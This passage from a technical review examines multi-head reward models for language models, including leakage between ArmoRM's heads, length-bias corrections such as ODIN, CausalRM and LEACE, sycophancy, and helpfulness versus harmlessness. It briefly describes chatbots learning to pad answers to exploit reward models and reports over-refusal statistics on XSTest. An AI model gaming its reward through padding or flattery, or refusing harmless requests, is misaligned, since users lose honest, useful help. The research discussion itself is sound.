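In all three pairs, the heads have more in common than their ratings do. Researchers already use such heads as separate measures. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), for example, uses ArmoRM's HelpSteer helpfulness head and its UltraFeedback honesty head to represent two human preferences, along with a second reward model for each preference. If the two heads leak into each other, a benchmark adjusted to predict honesty will partly predict helpfulness.

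The excess may not all be leakage. The two columns use different answers, and one language model's answers may differ mostly in overall quality. Noise in the ratings can also produce an excess without any leakage, as it did with fuel and risk. For helpfulness and correctness, independent rating errors with 15% of the true quality's variance would explain the whole gap. That much noise is likely, because HelpSteer had one rater per answer, and early in HelpSteer2's collection, agreement between raters on helpfulness was only 0.465, where 1 is perfect. For honesty and truthfulness, the errors would need 35% to 37% of the true quality's variance to explain the gap.

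Rating errors can also raise the baseline, and HelpSteer2 shows signs of this. After training and filtering, agreement between two raters reached 0.791 for helpfulness and 0.793 for correctness. If these figures approximate the reliability of one rater's marks, the average of three raters is about 92% reliable. With independent errors, the correlation between the two averaged ratings would then stay below about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The actual correlation is 0.943, so the two ratings must share some errors. A rater who overestimates an answer's helpfulness probably overestimates its correctness too, which is the halo effect again. Zhang and colleagues similarly assume, in the theory behind their reward model, that errors in the preference label correlate positively with errors in the attribute labels.

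Language models don't necessarily show a stronger halo effect than human raters. On one set of essays, *LLM Judges as Raters* found a median residual halo of 0.19 for language models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On a second set, the median for language models was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the two human raters.

So the label correlation can be too low or too high as a baseline, depending on which kind of error dominates. The table is good evidence that ArmoRM's heads are hard to tell apart on ordinary answers, but weaker evidence that they leak.

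### An audit of the individual heads

An informal audit from 2026, which a forum's filter rejected as LLM-assisted writing, tests the heads one at a time. Its author ran ArmoRM on 1,600 answers from a public preference dataset and found rank correlations of 0.943 between the helpfulness and correctness heads and 0.863 between the safety and honesty heads. The author concluded that the heads can't be controlled independently.

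The first figure is no higher than the correlation between human ratings in HelpSteer2. Compared with the older HelpSteer ratings, which the heads were trained on, it gives an excess of 0.45 nats. Both comparisons are rough because the audit used ranks and different answers. For safety and honesty, there is no human correlation to subtract, because none of ArmoRM's training answers has both ratings and HelpSteer2 has neither.

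A more basic problem is that the audit lists four heads that don't exist in ArmoRM ("engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness"), so some of its names for the outputs must be wrong. The five HelpSteer heads seem to be labelled correctly. The verbosity head scored the wordier answer higher in 95% of 200 pairs chosen to differ mainly in verbosity. But it isn't clear which output the audit calls "safety", so its results for that head may describe a different one.

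That caution applies to the audit's most interesting test, which used 200 pairs of answers from HelpSteer2. The answers in each pair differed by at least two points in helpfulness and by at most one point on each of the other four scales. The "safety" head picked the more helpful answer in 71.0% of the pairs, and the helpfulness head did so in 67.0%. The author took this as proof that the heads can't separate the two qualities even under controlled conditions.

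One head ordered 142 pairs correctly and the other 134. Both scored the same 200 pairs, so only the pairs on which they disagreed matter. A net difference of eight would be significant at the usual 5% level only if they disagreed on 12 pairs or fewer. Their rank correlation in the audit is 0.706, and two normally distributed scores with that correlation order a pair differently about a quarter of the time, or on about 50 of the 200 pairs. With 50 disagreements, a gap of eight or more in either direction would arise by chance about three times in ten. The author also compared the helpfulness head with eighteen others and highlighted the ones that beat it, which makes a small lead even less surprising.

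The "safety" head's score, far above 50%, is significant because it shows that this output, whichever it was, responded to something that changes with helpfulness. But the pairs don't isolate helpfulness very well. In HelpSteer2, a two-point gap in helpfulness comes with an average gap of 1.9 points in correctness, so many of the selected pairs probably still differ by a full point in correctness, in the same direction. They may also differ in safety, which the raters didn't score.

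The HelpSteer2 paper reports the opposite relationship in its own reward model, a version of Llama 3 70B with five heads. The model was trained without safety ratings but ranked 92.8% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly, compared with 56.8% for a model with the same base trained on HelpSteer. The paper suggests an "implicit association between helpful responses and general safety". This is a real overlap between the components if raters consider a polite refusal the most helpful answer to a dangerous request, but it is leakage if the heads learned to favour cautious wording in general. The model's trunk was trained together with its heads, but the paper doesn't report how strongly the heads correlate, so the model can't serve as an unfrozen control for ArmoRM.

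### Orthogonal weights, correlated outputs

The audit's author also compared the heads' weight vectors and found them nearly orthogonal. The angles between the vectors accounted for only 28% of the variation in how strongly the heads' outputs correlated. The author inferred that the trunk, not the heads, mixes the qualities together.

Heads with orthogonal weights can have strongly correlated outputs without leaking, as the exact least-squares heads for fuel and risk showed. The correlation can be extreme in a language model, where a few directions often account for most of the variance in the features. Suppose one feature has variance 100 and another, uncorrelated with the first, has variance 1. Heads with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but their outputs have a correlation of 99/101 ≈ 0.98. This could be due to leakage, or the heads could be correctly predicting two components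 that are nearly the same.

The ratings determine the weights, whereas the audit treats the weights as a property of the architecture. Where a feature hardly varies, noise in the ratings has a large effect on its weight. Two heads can therefore differ widely in weights that barely affect their scores, which makes their weight vectors look more independent than the scores are.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, gives another reason to be careful about interpreting a reward model from its weights. A language model's final features are the sum of contributions from its layers, so multiplying each contribution by the head's weights gives its share of the score. Nadaf compared these shares with the effects of patching. ArmoRM has 64 components, an attention block and a feedforward block in each of 32 layers. For each component, Nadaf replaced the activity from a preferred answer with the activity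 from the rejected one and measured how much the score changed.

If the shares showed what causes the score, the two rankings of the components would agree. Their rank correlation was −0.28 on a pair of answers that tested helpfulness, 0.13 on a correctness pair and 0.08 on a safety pair, averaging −0.03. In a second reward model, Skywork, the average was −0.26. Nadaf suggests that later layers can often make up for a missing contribution, while damage to the early layers spreads through all the layers after them.

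The result comes from one pair of answers for each quality and concerns the average of ArmoRM's nineteen weight vectors, so "helpfulness" describes the pair of answers, not the head. It affects how to look for the source of leakage, though it doesn't measure leakage itself. If a layer appears to contribute safety signal to the helpfulness score, only an intervention can show whether removing that layer's contribution would change the score.

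Nadaf also found that the layers contributing most to the score varied more between qualities in ArmoRM than in Skywork, which has a single score. The ten largest contributors overlapped by 0.43 to 0.67 across qualities in ArmoRM (1 means identical sets) and by 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's multiple objectives. That seems doubtful, because ArmoRM's trunk was also trained on a single preference score and did not change after the nineteen heads were added. The averaged weight vector, the trunk's training data or the choice of pairs could each explain the difference.

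### Larger heads on a frozen trunk

A linear head can use only information that is linearly decodable from the frozen features. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) gives each head more capacity by adding a separate small transformer for each one on top of a frozen language model, gpt-oss-20b. Its reward model scores the questions that reviewers ask about scientific papers, with one head each for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. This design combines gradient stopping with separate encoders.

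They trained it on expert judgements from a set of 572 questions and tested four combinations of head and trunk. The figures are accuracies averaged over the three qualities, with features pooled from the last 50 tokens.

| | Frozen trunk | Trainable trunk |
|---|---|---|
| Small standard heads | 65% | 67% |
| Transformer heads | 72% | 73% |

Freezing the trunk lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points, while larger heads raised it by six or seven. A designer can apparently stop heads from interfering with one another through the trunk without losing much accuracy, at least on this task.

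A larger head could leak less or more than a linear one. It can recover a distinction that a linear head misses, such as the noisy difference between fuel and risk, if the features still contain the information. It can also fit a chance correlation between effort and evidence more closely, especially with so few examples. Sharma and colleagues trained frozen and unfrozen versions on the same labels, so comparing the correlations between the three heads in each version would directly test how freezing affects leakage.

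## Length and quality: correlation penalties and adversaries in language reward models

ArmoRM subtracts verbosity from its heads after training. Other reward models address length during training, by shaping the heads or the features. Length is a convenient test case for leakage because a program can count an answer's tokens exactly, so the length measurement has no rating error. Length is also a practical problem because people often prefer longer answers, a reward model learns this preference, and a chatbot trained against that model learns to pad its answers.

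### ODIN: a length head to throw away

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built a reward model with two linear heads on one trunk, a quality head with output rQ and a length head with output rL. Token counts provide labels for length, but nothing labels quality directly, because the raters only chose the better of two answers. The main loss is therefore the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum of the heads:

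L_pref = −log σ( rQ(chosen) + rL(chosen) − rQ(rejected) − rL(rejected) ).

As in Monster-Treasure, a loss on the sum doesn't determine the split. Chen and colleagues add a length loss to settle it:

L_length = |ρ(rQ, length)| − ρ(rL, length),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation across the answers in a training batch. It pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards 0 and the length head's towards 1. An orthogonality loss also pushes the heads' weight vectors towards a right angle:

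L_orth = |wQ'wL|.

A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both penalties and leave the length head to do all the ranking. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues use weight normalisation, which handles a weight vector's direction separately from its size. They give the penalties a weight of 1, so the full loss is

L_pref + L_length(chosen) + L_length(rejected) + L_orth.

The length loss applies separately to preferred and rejected answers, so preferred answers can score higher as a group even though they tend to be longer. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the length head and use rQ alone as the chatbot's reward.

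### What each loss contributed

The trunk was Vicuna-7B, a chatbot model from 2023, and training updated all its layers. The data came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The preprint version, *ODIN* (2024), reports 22,065 training examples.

| | One head | Two heads, length loss only | Two heads, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with length | 0.451 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
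| Kendall correlation with length | 0.422 | −0.04 | 0.008 |
| Spearman correlation with length | 0.338 | −0.05 | 0.006 |
| Accuracy | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when the preferred answer is longer | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the preferred answer is shorter | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

The Kendall and Spearman figures for the one-head model are probably swapped, because Kendall's is normally the smaller. For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.45, Kendall's would be about 0.30 and Spearman's about 0.43. Either way, both fell almost to zero.

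The length loss accounted for nearly all of the drop in correlation. On its own, it brought the Pearson correlation from 0.451 to −0.05 without lowering accuracy. Adding the orthogonality loss changed the correlation by another 0.02 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Chen and colleagues didn't test the orthogonality loss alone, but there is little reason to expect a large effect, since heads with orthogonal weights can still have strongly correlated outputs. However, they report that chatbots trained with both losses did better than those trained with only the length loss.

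The last two rows of the table are less encouraging than the correlations. The gap between them, which the paper doesn't calculate, is 47.5 points for the one-head model, 38.5 with the length loss and 37.0 with both losses. With both losses, the Pearson correlation shrank by 93%, but the gap shrank by only 22%. When the better answer was the shorter one, the quality head still chose the wrong answer more than half the time.

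### Zero correlation across prompts, a preference within them

One explanation is that the length loss uses answers to many prompts at once, whereas accuracy depends on which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. A head can therefore bring its correlation with length to zero without changing which answer it prefers in any pair.

Write an answer's length as m + d, where m is the typical length of answers to that prompt and d is this answer's departure from it. Suppose m and d are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the quality head outputs d − m. Its covariance with length is

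cov(d − m, m + d) = var(d) − var(m) = 0,

so the quality head incurs no length penalty. But two answers to the same prompt share the same m, so the longer one always wins. The −m term costs nothing in the preference loss either, because it cancels in every pair.

Chen and colleagues don't report correlations within prompts, so their paper doesn't show how much this happened in their model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) show that the pooled correlation can fall without a fall in the correlation within prompts. They tested an existing correction that adjusts a finished reward model's scores for length across all prompts. On sets of 64 answers per prompt, it reduced the average size of the pooled correlation in five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037, while the average size of the correlation within prompts went from 0.10 to 0.12.

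That matters because developers often have a chatbot write several answers to one prompt and keep the one that scores highest. Even if scores are uncorrelated with length across prompts, the longest answer to each prompt can still score highest every time.

A score that rises with length up to a point and then falls can also have a near-zero correlation with length. The penalty is noisy too, because with 128 examples in a batch, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.09 in either direction.

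### When longer answers really are better

The gap in accuracy may also reflect a real connection between length and quality. Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. If they preferred the shorter one in the other 34%, the accuracies imply that the one-head model picked the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and ODIN's quality head in about 73%. These rates are 12 and 7 points higher than the raters' own.

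Even the remaining 7 points may not be leakage. Suppose the answer that is actually better is longer in 81% of pairs, raters choose the worse answer in 24%, and the quality head chooses the worse answer in 13%, with neither kind of error depending on length. The head's accuracy would then be about 82% when the preferred answer is longer and 45% when it is shorter, almost exactly what Chen and colleagues found. The 81% figure is a strong assumption, and the numbers were chosen to fit, but the example shows that we can't tell from the accuracies alone how much length has leaked into the quality head.

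If the link is real, ODIN's losses ask for the wrong head. Let q be true quality and let length, L, have a correlation of 0.3 with it, both with variance 1. Ignoring the separate treatment of preferred and rejected answers, the heads

rQ = q − 0.3 L and rL = 0.3 L

sum to q, so they rank answers as well as possible. The quality head has no correlation with length and the length head has a perfect one. A trainable trunk can arrange its features so that the weights are orthogonal too. Every loss is then as low as it can be, yet the quality head deducts 0.3 for each unit of length in two equally good answers. This is the failure of independence penalties on correlated components.

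If the raters' preference for length is pure bias, the same deduction is correct. The two cases look the same in preference data, because a rater who likes an answer for its length and one who likes it for the extra step it contains record the same choice.

Chen and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of chatbots they trained, matched by average answer length so that a judge's preference for long answers would matter less. GPT-4 judged answers to 300 prompts, and the chatbots trained with ODIN did better at every average length from 210 tokens up. Eight students also preferred them to chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model and a direct penalty on length. This is good evidence that ODIN makes a more useful reward. It is weaker evidence about leakage, and answers from some of the ODIN-trained chatbots still averaged 260 tokens, compared with 220 before training.

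### A factored reward model with an adversary

ODIN needs to know in advance that length is the problem. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate quality from everything irrelevant without naming what is irrelevant. Their model, CausalRM, divides the trunk's output instead of the score:

1. The trunk turns a prompt and an answer into a feature vector h.
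2. An encoder turns h into two shorter vectors, a causal part c with 128 numbers and a non-causal part n with 512. Both include some random noise during training.
3. A linear reward head reads only c.
4. A decoder reconstructs h from c and n together, which encourages the two parts to keep the information in h.
5. A second linear head, the adversary, reads only n and tries to predict which answer the raters preferred.

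A gradient reversal layer sits between n and the adversary. It passes n forward unchanged, but flips the sign of the training signal on the way back. The adversary therefore learns to predict the preference, while the same signal teaches the encoder to make it fail. With the paper's weights, the encoder minimises

L_pref + 0.001 (KL_c + KL_n) + 0.001 L_rec − 0.05 L_adv,

where L_rec is the reconstruction error and L_adv is the adversary's Bradley–Terry loss. The KL terms pull each part towards a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information it can hold.

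Yang and colleagues tested for length bias on maths problems. They sorted the preferred answers into groups by length, averaged the reward in each group, and took the standard deviation of those averages. If the reward didn't depend on length, the standard deviation would be near zero.

To test sycophancy, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of training dialogues. In the test set, 30% of each kind of answer began with the phrase, so it was no longer correlated with quality. The table below also includes MMD, a penalty that, like ODIN, requires specifying which unwanted property to target.

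| | Length sensitivity, maths | Accuracy, maths | Accuracy, dialogue with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRM | 0.03 | 70.1% | 70.6% |
| CausalRM without the adversary | 0.13 | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| One part instead of two | 0.14 | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| ODIN | 0.12 | 68.8% | 66.7% |
| MMD | 0.09 | 69.3% | 67.1% |

An ordinary reward model scored 59.2% on the dialogues with the phrase, 11.4 points below the same kind of model trained on clean data. CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. Its reconstruction loss made little difference, since accuracy was still 70.2% without it. The KL terms mattered most, and removing both lowered accuracy to 46.0%, worse than guessing.

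Yang and colleagues also ran an intervention in which they changed only the final answer in a maths solution from right to wrong and checked whether the reward fell. It fell in 86.1% of cases with CausalRM and 65.0% with the ordinary model. This shows that the reward head responds to correctness, but it doesn't test whether the head also responds to length.

The length test has the same weakness as ODIN's correlation, because it averages over different problems. Harder problems need longer solutions, and a score that is flat across length groups could still favour the longer or the shorter of two solutions to the same problem.

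### The direction the adversary leaves open

The adversary penalises reward information in the non-causal part. The leak that harms a user is the opposite one, in which information about length or flattering phrases enters c, the part that the reward head reads. No loss penalises that leak specifically. The KL term penalises any information in c, but length can still be encoded there if it improves predictions of the raters' choices enough to outweigh the penalty.

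The adversary may make this worse. In the sycophancy test, someone who saw only whether each answer had the phrase, and guessed when both or neither did, would predict the preferred answer 80% of the time. If the encoder stored the phrase in n, the adversary could do the same. Gradient reversal therefore discourages the encoder from storing the phrase in n, where it is meant to go, while the preference loss encourages storing it in c.

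CausalRM's scores still improved, and removing the adversary made them worse, but the losses don't explain why. Yang and colleagues say that the adversary suppresses leakage into the non-causal part, but they report no test of how well either part predicts length or the phrase. They also prove that a model can recover the true causal factors under certain conditions, one of which is that c has the same distribution in several environments that differ only in irrelevant properties. However, no term in the training loss compares environments.

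To check this directly, one could train a new probe to predict length from c, then lengthen answers without changing their content and measure the change in reward. The probe alone wouldn't be enough, because the reward head might not use the length information in c.

### New probes find what the adversary missed

Even in the direction an adversary covers, its failure to predict something doesn't show that the information is gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used gradient reversal to hide the race, gender or age of a tweet's author from a network trained on another task, such as predicting sentiment. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. Then they froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its features.

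In the sentiment task, the attacker reached 56.0% accuracy, even though the adversary, with the same architecture and data, had ended at 49.0%, which on its own looks like complete removal. On tweets that neither network had seen in adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
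| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed between 16% and 59% of the attacker's accuracy above 50%. It probably didn't remove more because the encoder is trained only against the current adversary. The encoder can represent the attribute in a form that this adversary hasn't yet learned to detect, but that a new classifier can learn to detect with enough training. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the recoverable information.

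CausalRM's adversary is a single linear layer, weaker than the ones Elazar and Goldberg used, so information that a linear layer can't extract could remain in the non-causal part. Training a new, nonlinear probe on the finished model would show whether it does.

Elazar and Goldberg also measured how label correlation affects shared features. They changed the sentiment data so that one racial group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. Without an adversary, the attacker's accuracy at predicting race rose from 64.5% to 73.5%, although they trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, where sentiment did not predict race. The network had stored more about race because race had helped it predict sentiment.

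### Erasing a property exactly

A formula can replace the adversary if the goal is to block linear heads only. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest change to a set of features that leaves every feature uncorrelated with a chosen property. For features x with mean μ and covariance S, and a single property whose covariances with the features form the vector s, the new features are

x' = x − s · s'S⁻¹(x − μ) / (s'S⁻¹s).

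The term s'S⁻¹(x − μ) is the best linear prediction of the property from the features, up to a constant, and the formula subtracts the part of the features that correlates with it. After this subtraction, no linear predictor of a yes-or-no property can do better than a constant guess on the data used to fit the formula. The method doesn't rely on beating a particular adversary, so a newly trained linear probe fails too.

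When the property is known for every example, as length is, *LEACE* gives a version that changes the features even less. This version regresses each feature on the property and keeps the residual. For a linear head, this has the same effect as ArmoRM's verbosity correction, with true length in place of the verbosity score.

The guarantee holds exactly only on the fitting data and covers only linear predictors, so a small neural network may still recover the property. Correlated components cause a deeper problem. In the driving example, after risk is erased, a fuel head can use only x1 − 0.9 x2, the same distorted score that ArmoRM's correction would give. This score still reveals risk among drives with the same fuel cost.

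In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that if a task label and an unwanted attribute are associated, no features can hide the attribute from linear predictors both overall and within each task group while keeping a linear signal for the task. They applied LEACE to features from four image models, using 85 pairs of facial attributes, and could still detect the erased attribute within task groups in all four models.

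Their alternative removes only the differences within each task group. In the driving example, it would remove x2 and leave x1 untouched, which is what a correct fuel head needs. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, it recovered most of the task accuracy lost with LEACE. Like Funke and colleagues' conditional penalty, it needs labels for both the task and the attribute. Reward models have no such label for quality, only the raters' choices.

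### Length bias in 2026

Fein and colleagues tested length bias by changing length directly. They took grade-school maths problems and collected three solutions to each from a language model: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a longer rewrite of the correct one averaging 477. They checked how often each of five reward models scored each correct version above the incorrect one. A model without length bias would do so equally often for both versions.

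They also tried a simple form of linear erasure. They averaged the trunk's features over the long correct solutions and over the short ones, took the direction between the two averages, and removed it from the features. This makes the two averages equal, as LEACE would, but unlike LEACE it doesn't keep the change to the features as small as possible.

The last column below shows how strongly each original model's score correlates with length on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models.

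| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution, direction removed | Correlation with length, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.27 |

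DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, has the familiar bias toward longer text. Its 83.7% score came almost entirely from this bias, and it couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for length, and they now too often score a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one.

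The rewrites are an imperfect intervention because they may add mistakes or tedious padding as well as words. A reader might reasonably mark an answer down for padding, but not below a wrong answer.

In the newer models, the correlation and the intervention suggest opposite length biases. All four models' scores rise with length on RewardBench 2, yet all four did worse when the correct solution was longer. A penalty that forced the correlation to zero would probably make them penalize long answers even more. Removing the length direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B raised its accuracy on long solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, but also raised its correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44, which counts as a worse result by ODIN's measure.

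The repair also worked on new data. When each model chose among 64 answers to the same maths problem, removing the length direction reduced the average size of the correlation within prompts from 0.076 to 0.007. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Some models encode length in several directions. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to tell long solutions from short ones, removed the direction it used, and trained a new classifier. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the new classifier scored 0.51 on AllenAI-Llama-8B but 0.77 on Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The 0.77 score isn't a failure of exact erasure, because removing a classifier's direction doesn't make the averages for long and short solutions equal.

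Sycophancy was harder to remove than length. Fein and colleagues tested agreement with a user's suggested answer, a more demanding test than a fixed opening phrase. The models accepted a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time on questions they otherwise got right. Removing a single "agreement" direction often reduced useful agreement as well. On maths questions, the removal made AllenAI-Llama-8B less likely to accept a correct suggestion when the model would otherwise have been wrong (from 96% to 28%) and more likely to accept a wrong one (from 76% to 89%).

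## Helpfulness and harmlessness: joint training against separate models

ODIN and CausalRM try to keep unwanted signal out of a head that reads a shared trunk. Developers can instead train a separate language model for each component, much as some robotics researchers train one critic per skill. Using two models doubles the computation, and each model learns only from its own labels. Helpfulness and harmlessness are a natural pair to test because they often conflict. For example, the most helpful answer to a dangerous request may also be the most harmful.

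### Fifty-four reward models

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied how the two goals interact by training reward models on helpfulness preferences, harmlessness preferences, or both. They started from six pretrained language models, three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and trained each one on each set of preferences with three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models. The data came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 161,000 examples with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts.

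Each of these models has a single output, so the study tests a shared trunk but not separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness. This probably makes joint training look worse than it would with two heads. When a user asks for something dangerous, the helpfulness data tend to favour a full answer and the harmlessness data a refusal. Two heads could rank these responses in opposite orders, but a single score can't, however good the model's features are.

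The conflict is easy to see on XSTest, which contains dangerous prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table shows how often each kind of model scored the right response higher. The last column is the unweighted average of the other two.

| Trained on | Should refuse | Should respond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
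| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The harmlessness models had mostly learned to prefer refusals, and the helpfulness models had learned to prefer answers. Neither kind did much better than guessing overall, and the mixed models beat both.

Tanwar and Atanasova still conclude that joint training causes substantial interference, because the mixed models often score lower than the better specialist on a given task. The size of the shortfall depends on the tasks. On the paper's 17 helpfulness tasks, the mixed models averaged 50.3%, compared with 51.3% for the helpfulness models. On the eight harmlessness tasks, they averaged 60.6%, compared with 70.8% for the harmlessness models, but six of those eight tasks mainly reward refusing.

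The paper's own measure of the loss is behavioural retention, the fraction of test items solved by at least one of the two specialists that the mixed model also solves. Retention averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.6225 on harmlessness tasks. It was highest on ordinary instruction-following, at up to 0.958, and lowest on adversarial pairs built from similar prompts, at 0.238. Among the harmlessness tasks, it ranged from 0.326 to 0.872.

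These figures are weaker evidence about interference than they appear. When the specialists disagree on almost every item, one of them is nearly always right, so retention nearly equals the mixed model's accuracy. Retention was 0.43 and accuracy 42% for dangerous requests that a model should refuse, and 0.87 and 87% for offensive requests. The paper also lacks a baseline, such as the share of one helpfulness model's correct answers that a second helpfulness model with a different seed would also get right.

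Some of the interference may come from limited capacity, as in the one-unit trunk. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the mixed SmolLM2 models trailed the specialists by about 6 points with 135 million parameters, 4 points with 360 million and 1 point with 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend. All six models are very small by current standards, so the gap may be smaller in the models that developers use.

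### Finding and removing the neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the neurons (hidden units in the feed-forward layers) associated with each goal. They ran the helpfulness model on the helpfulness data, averaged each neuron's activation, and kept the tenth with the highest averages. They did the same for harmlessness with the harmlessness model and data.

They then set the selected neurons to zero and repeated the tests. Accuracy on the matching tasks fell by an average of 7.3 points in the helpfulness models and 12.9 points in the harmlessness models. Accuracy on the opposite tasks rose by 5.5 points and 1 point, respectively. The paper concludes that these neurons promote the matching goal and often suppress the other.

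A simpler explanation for the rise is that damage makes a model's choices more random. Seventeen of the tasks come from RewardBench and consist of pairs, so guessing would score 50%. Across these tasks and the two kinds of specialist, removing the neurons moved accuracy towards 50% in 33 of 34 results, and the exception was already within a percentage point of 50%. A harmlessness model that nearly always prefers refusals will prefer them less consistently once damaged, so its accuracy will rise wherever refusing was wrong. On the harmless XSTest prompts, accuracy rose from 5.8% to 32.8%.

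Zeroing the neurons did more damage than zeroing random ones, so they do matter. But the effect varied widely between models. On harmlessness tasks, the largest SmolLM2 harmlessness model lost 24.5 points, while the largest GPT-2 model lost none.

### Overlap between separately trained models

The helpfulness and harmlessness models relied on many of the same neurons, even though neither had trained on the other's data. Tanwar and Atanasova listed the neurons each model relied on and found that, of the neurons on at least one list, about 50% were on both.

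An overlap of 50% on this measure means that the lists share two-thirds of their members. The paper also says that the shared neurons are under 5% of all neurons, which would mean at most half of each list. Either figure is far above the 10% that two random tenths of the neurons would share (an overlap of about 5%). But that baseline is too low, because the selected neurons cluster in the late layers of every model. Random lists with the same number of neurons per layer already overlapped by 30%.

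Even 30% may be too low. The two specialists started from the same pretrained model, and a neuron that was very active on all conversation before training will probably still be very active in both afterwards, whether or not it affects either score. Scoring by magnitude selects such neurons. There is some reason to suspect this effect, because the harmlessness models overlapped with the mixed models by 50%, no more than with the helpfulness models, even though the mixed models had trained on the same harmlessness data. Comparing each list with the top tenth of neurons in the pretrained model would show how much of the overlap existed before this training.

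A common starting point probably isn't the whole explanation, though. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) trained versions of Llama 2 on different kinds of preference and found that the safety and helpfulness neurons were highly correlated, while neurons for other preferences correlated much less with either.

In the mixed reward models, zeroing the neurons on both lists lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons on only one list lowered it by at most 1.2 points. This is weaker evidence that the shared neurons have a special role than it looks, because they are probably among the most active, and the paper doesn't match the groups for size or activity.

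In the last experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching. They ran a mixed model, replaced the activations of the shared neurons with those from the helpfulness model, and recorded whether accuracy rose or fell. They then did the same with activations from the harmlessness model. A task scored +1 if both replacements moved accuracy the same way, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The shared neurons averaged −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with 0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks the averages were −0.04 and 0.09, a very small difference.

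They conclude that helpfulness and harmlessness compete for the same neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* reached a similar conclusion for chatbots. In the clearest case, moving the shared activations from a helpful model into a safe one raised helpfulness by 9.3 points and harmfulness by 9.7.

Some opposition is unavoidable on harmlessness tasks, because the two specialists prefer opposite answers to dangerous requests. Any neurons that carry those preferences will push the mixed model in opposite directions. But a neuron that carries both signals does not necessarily make a head leak. In the driving example, a trunk could pass on x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Each feature mixes fuel and risk, but a head that adds half of each gets fuel exactly, and a head that subtracts half the difference from half the sum gets risk. These models have only one head each, so they can't be used to test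 for leakage between heads.

### What separate encoders inherit

Most language reward models start from a pretrained model, so two "separate" encoders often start as copies of the same network. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differ systematically in the values they reward. The researchers traced these differences to the pretrained models, and found them again when they trained their own reward models while holding the source and quantity of data constant. If a pretrained model already associates two components, both copies begin with that association.

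The ridge example shows how it could survive training. Suppose the penalty of 0.1 applies to the distance from the starting weights instead of the distance from zero, as a rough model of brief fine-tuning. Each direction then ends up at a weighted average of what the data call for and where it started. With a correlation of 0.9, the sum of x1 and x2 moves 95% of the way to its correct weight, but the difference moves only half of the way. If the pretrained model's score follows risk alone, h = x2, the fuel head becomes

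h1 = 0.5 x1 + 0.5 x2.

This head has its own encoder and exact fuel labels but still responds to risk as strongly as to fuel. Starting the two encoders from different pretrained models would help only if those models had different associations. More examples in which fuel and risk vary independently would help in either case.

### The case for sharing

Zhang and colleagues argue that the preference head and the attribute heads in their model, SMORM, improve each other. Preference pairs are plentiful but good attribute ratings are scarce, and a shared trunk lets the attribute heads benefit from the pairs. The two datasets don't have to contain the same answers.

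The theory assumes that the heads are positively correlated. Let μ be the average difference in features between preferred and rejected answers, and let wk be the best weights for attribute head k. The assumption is that

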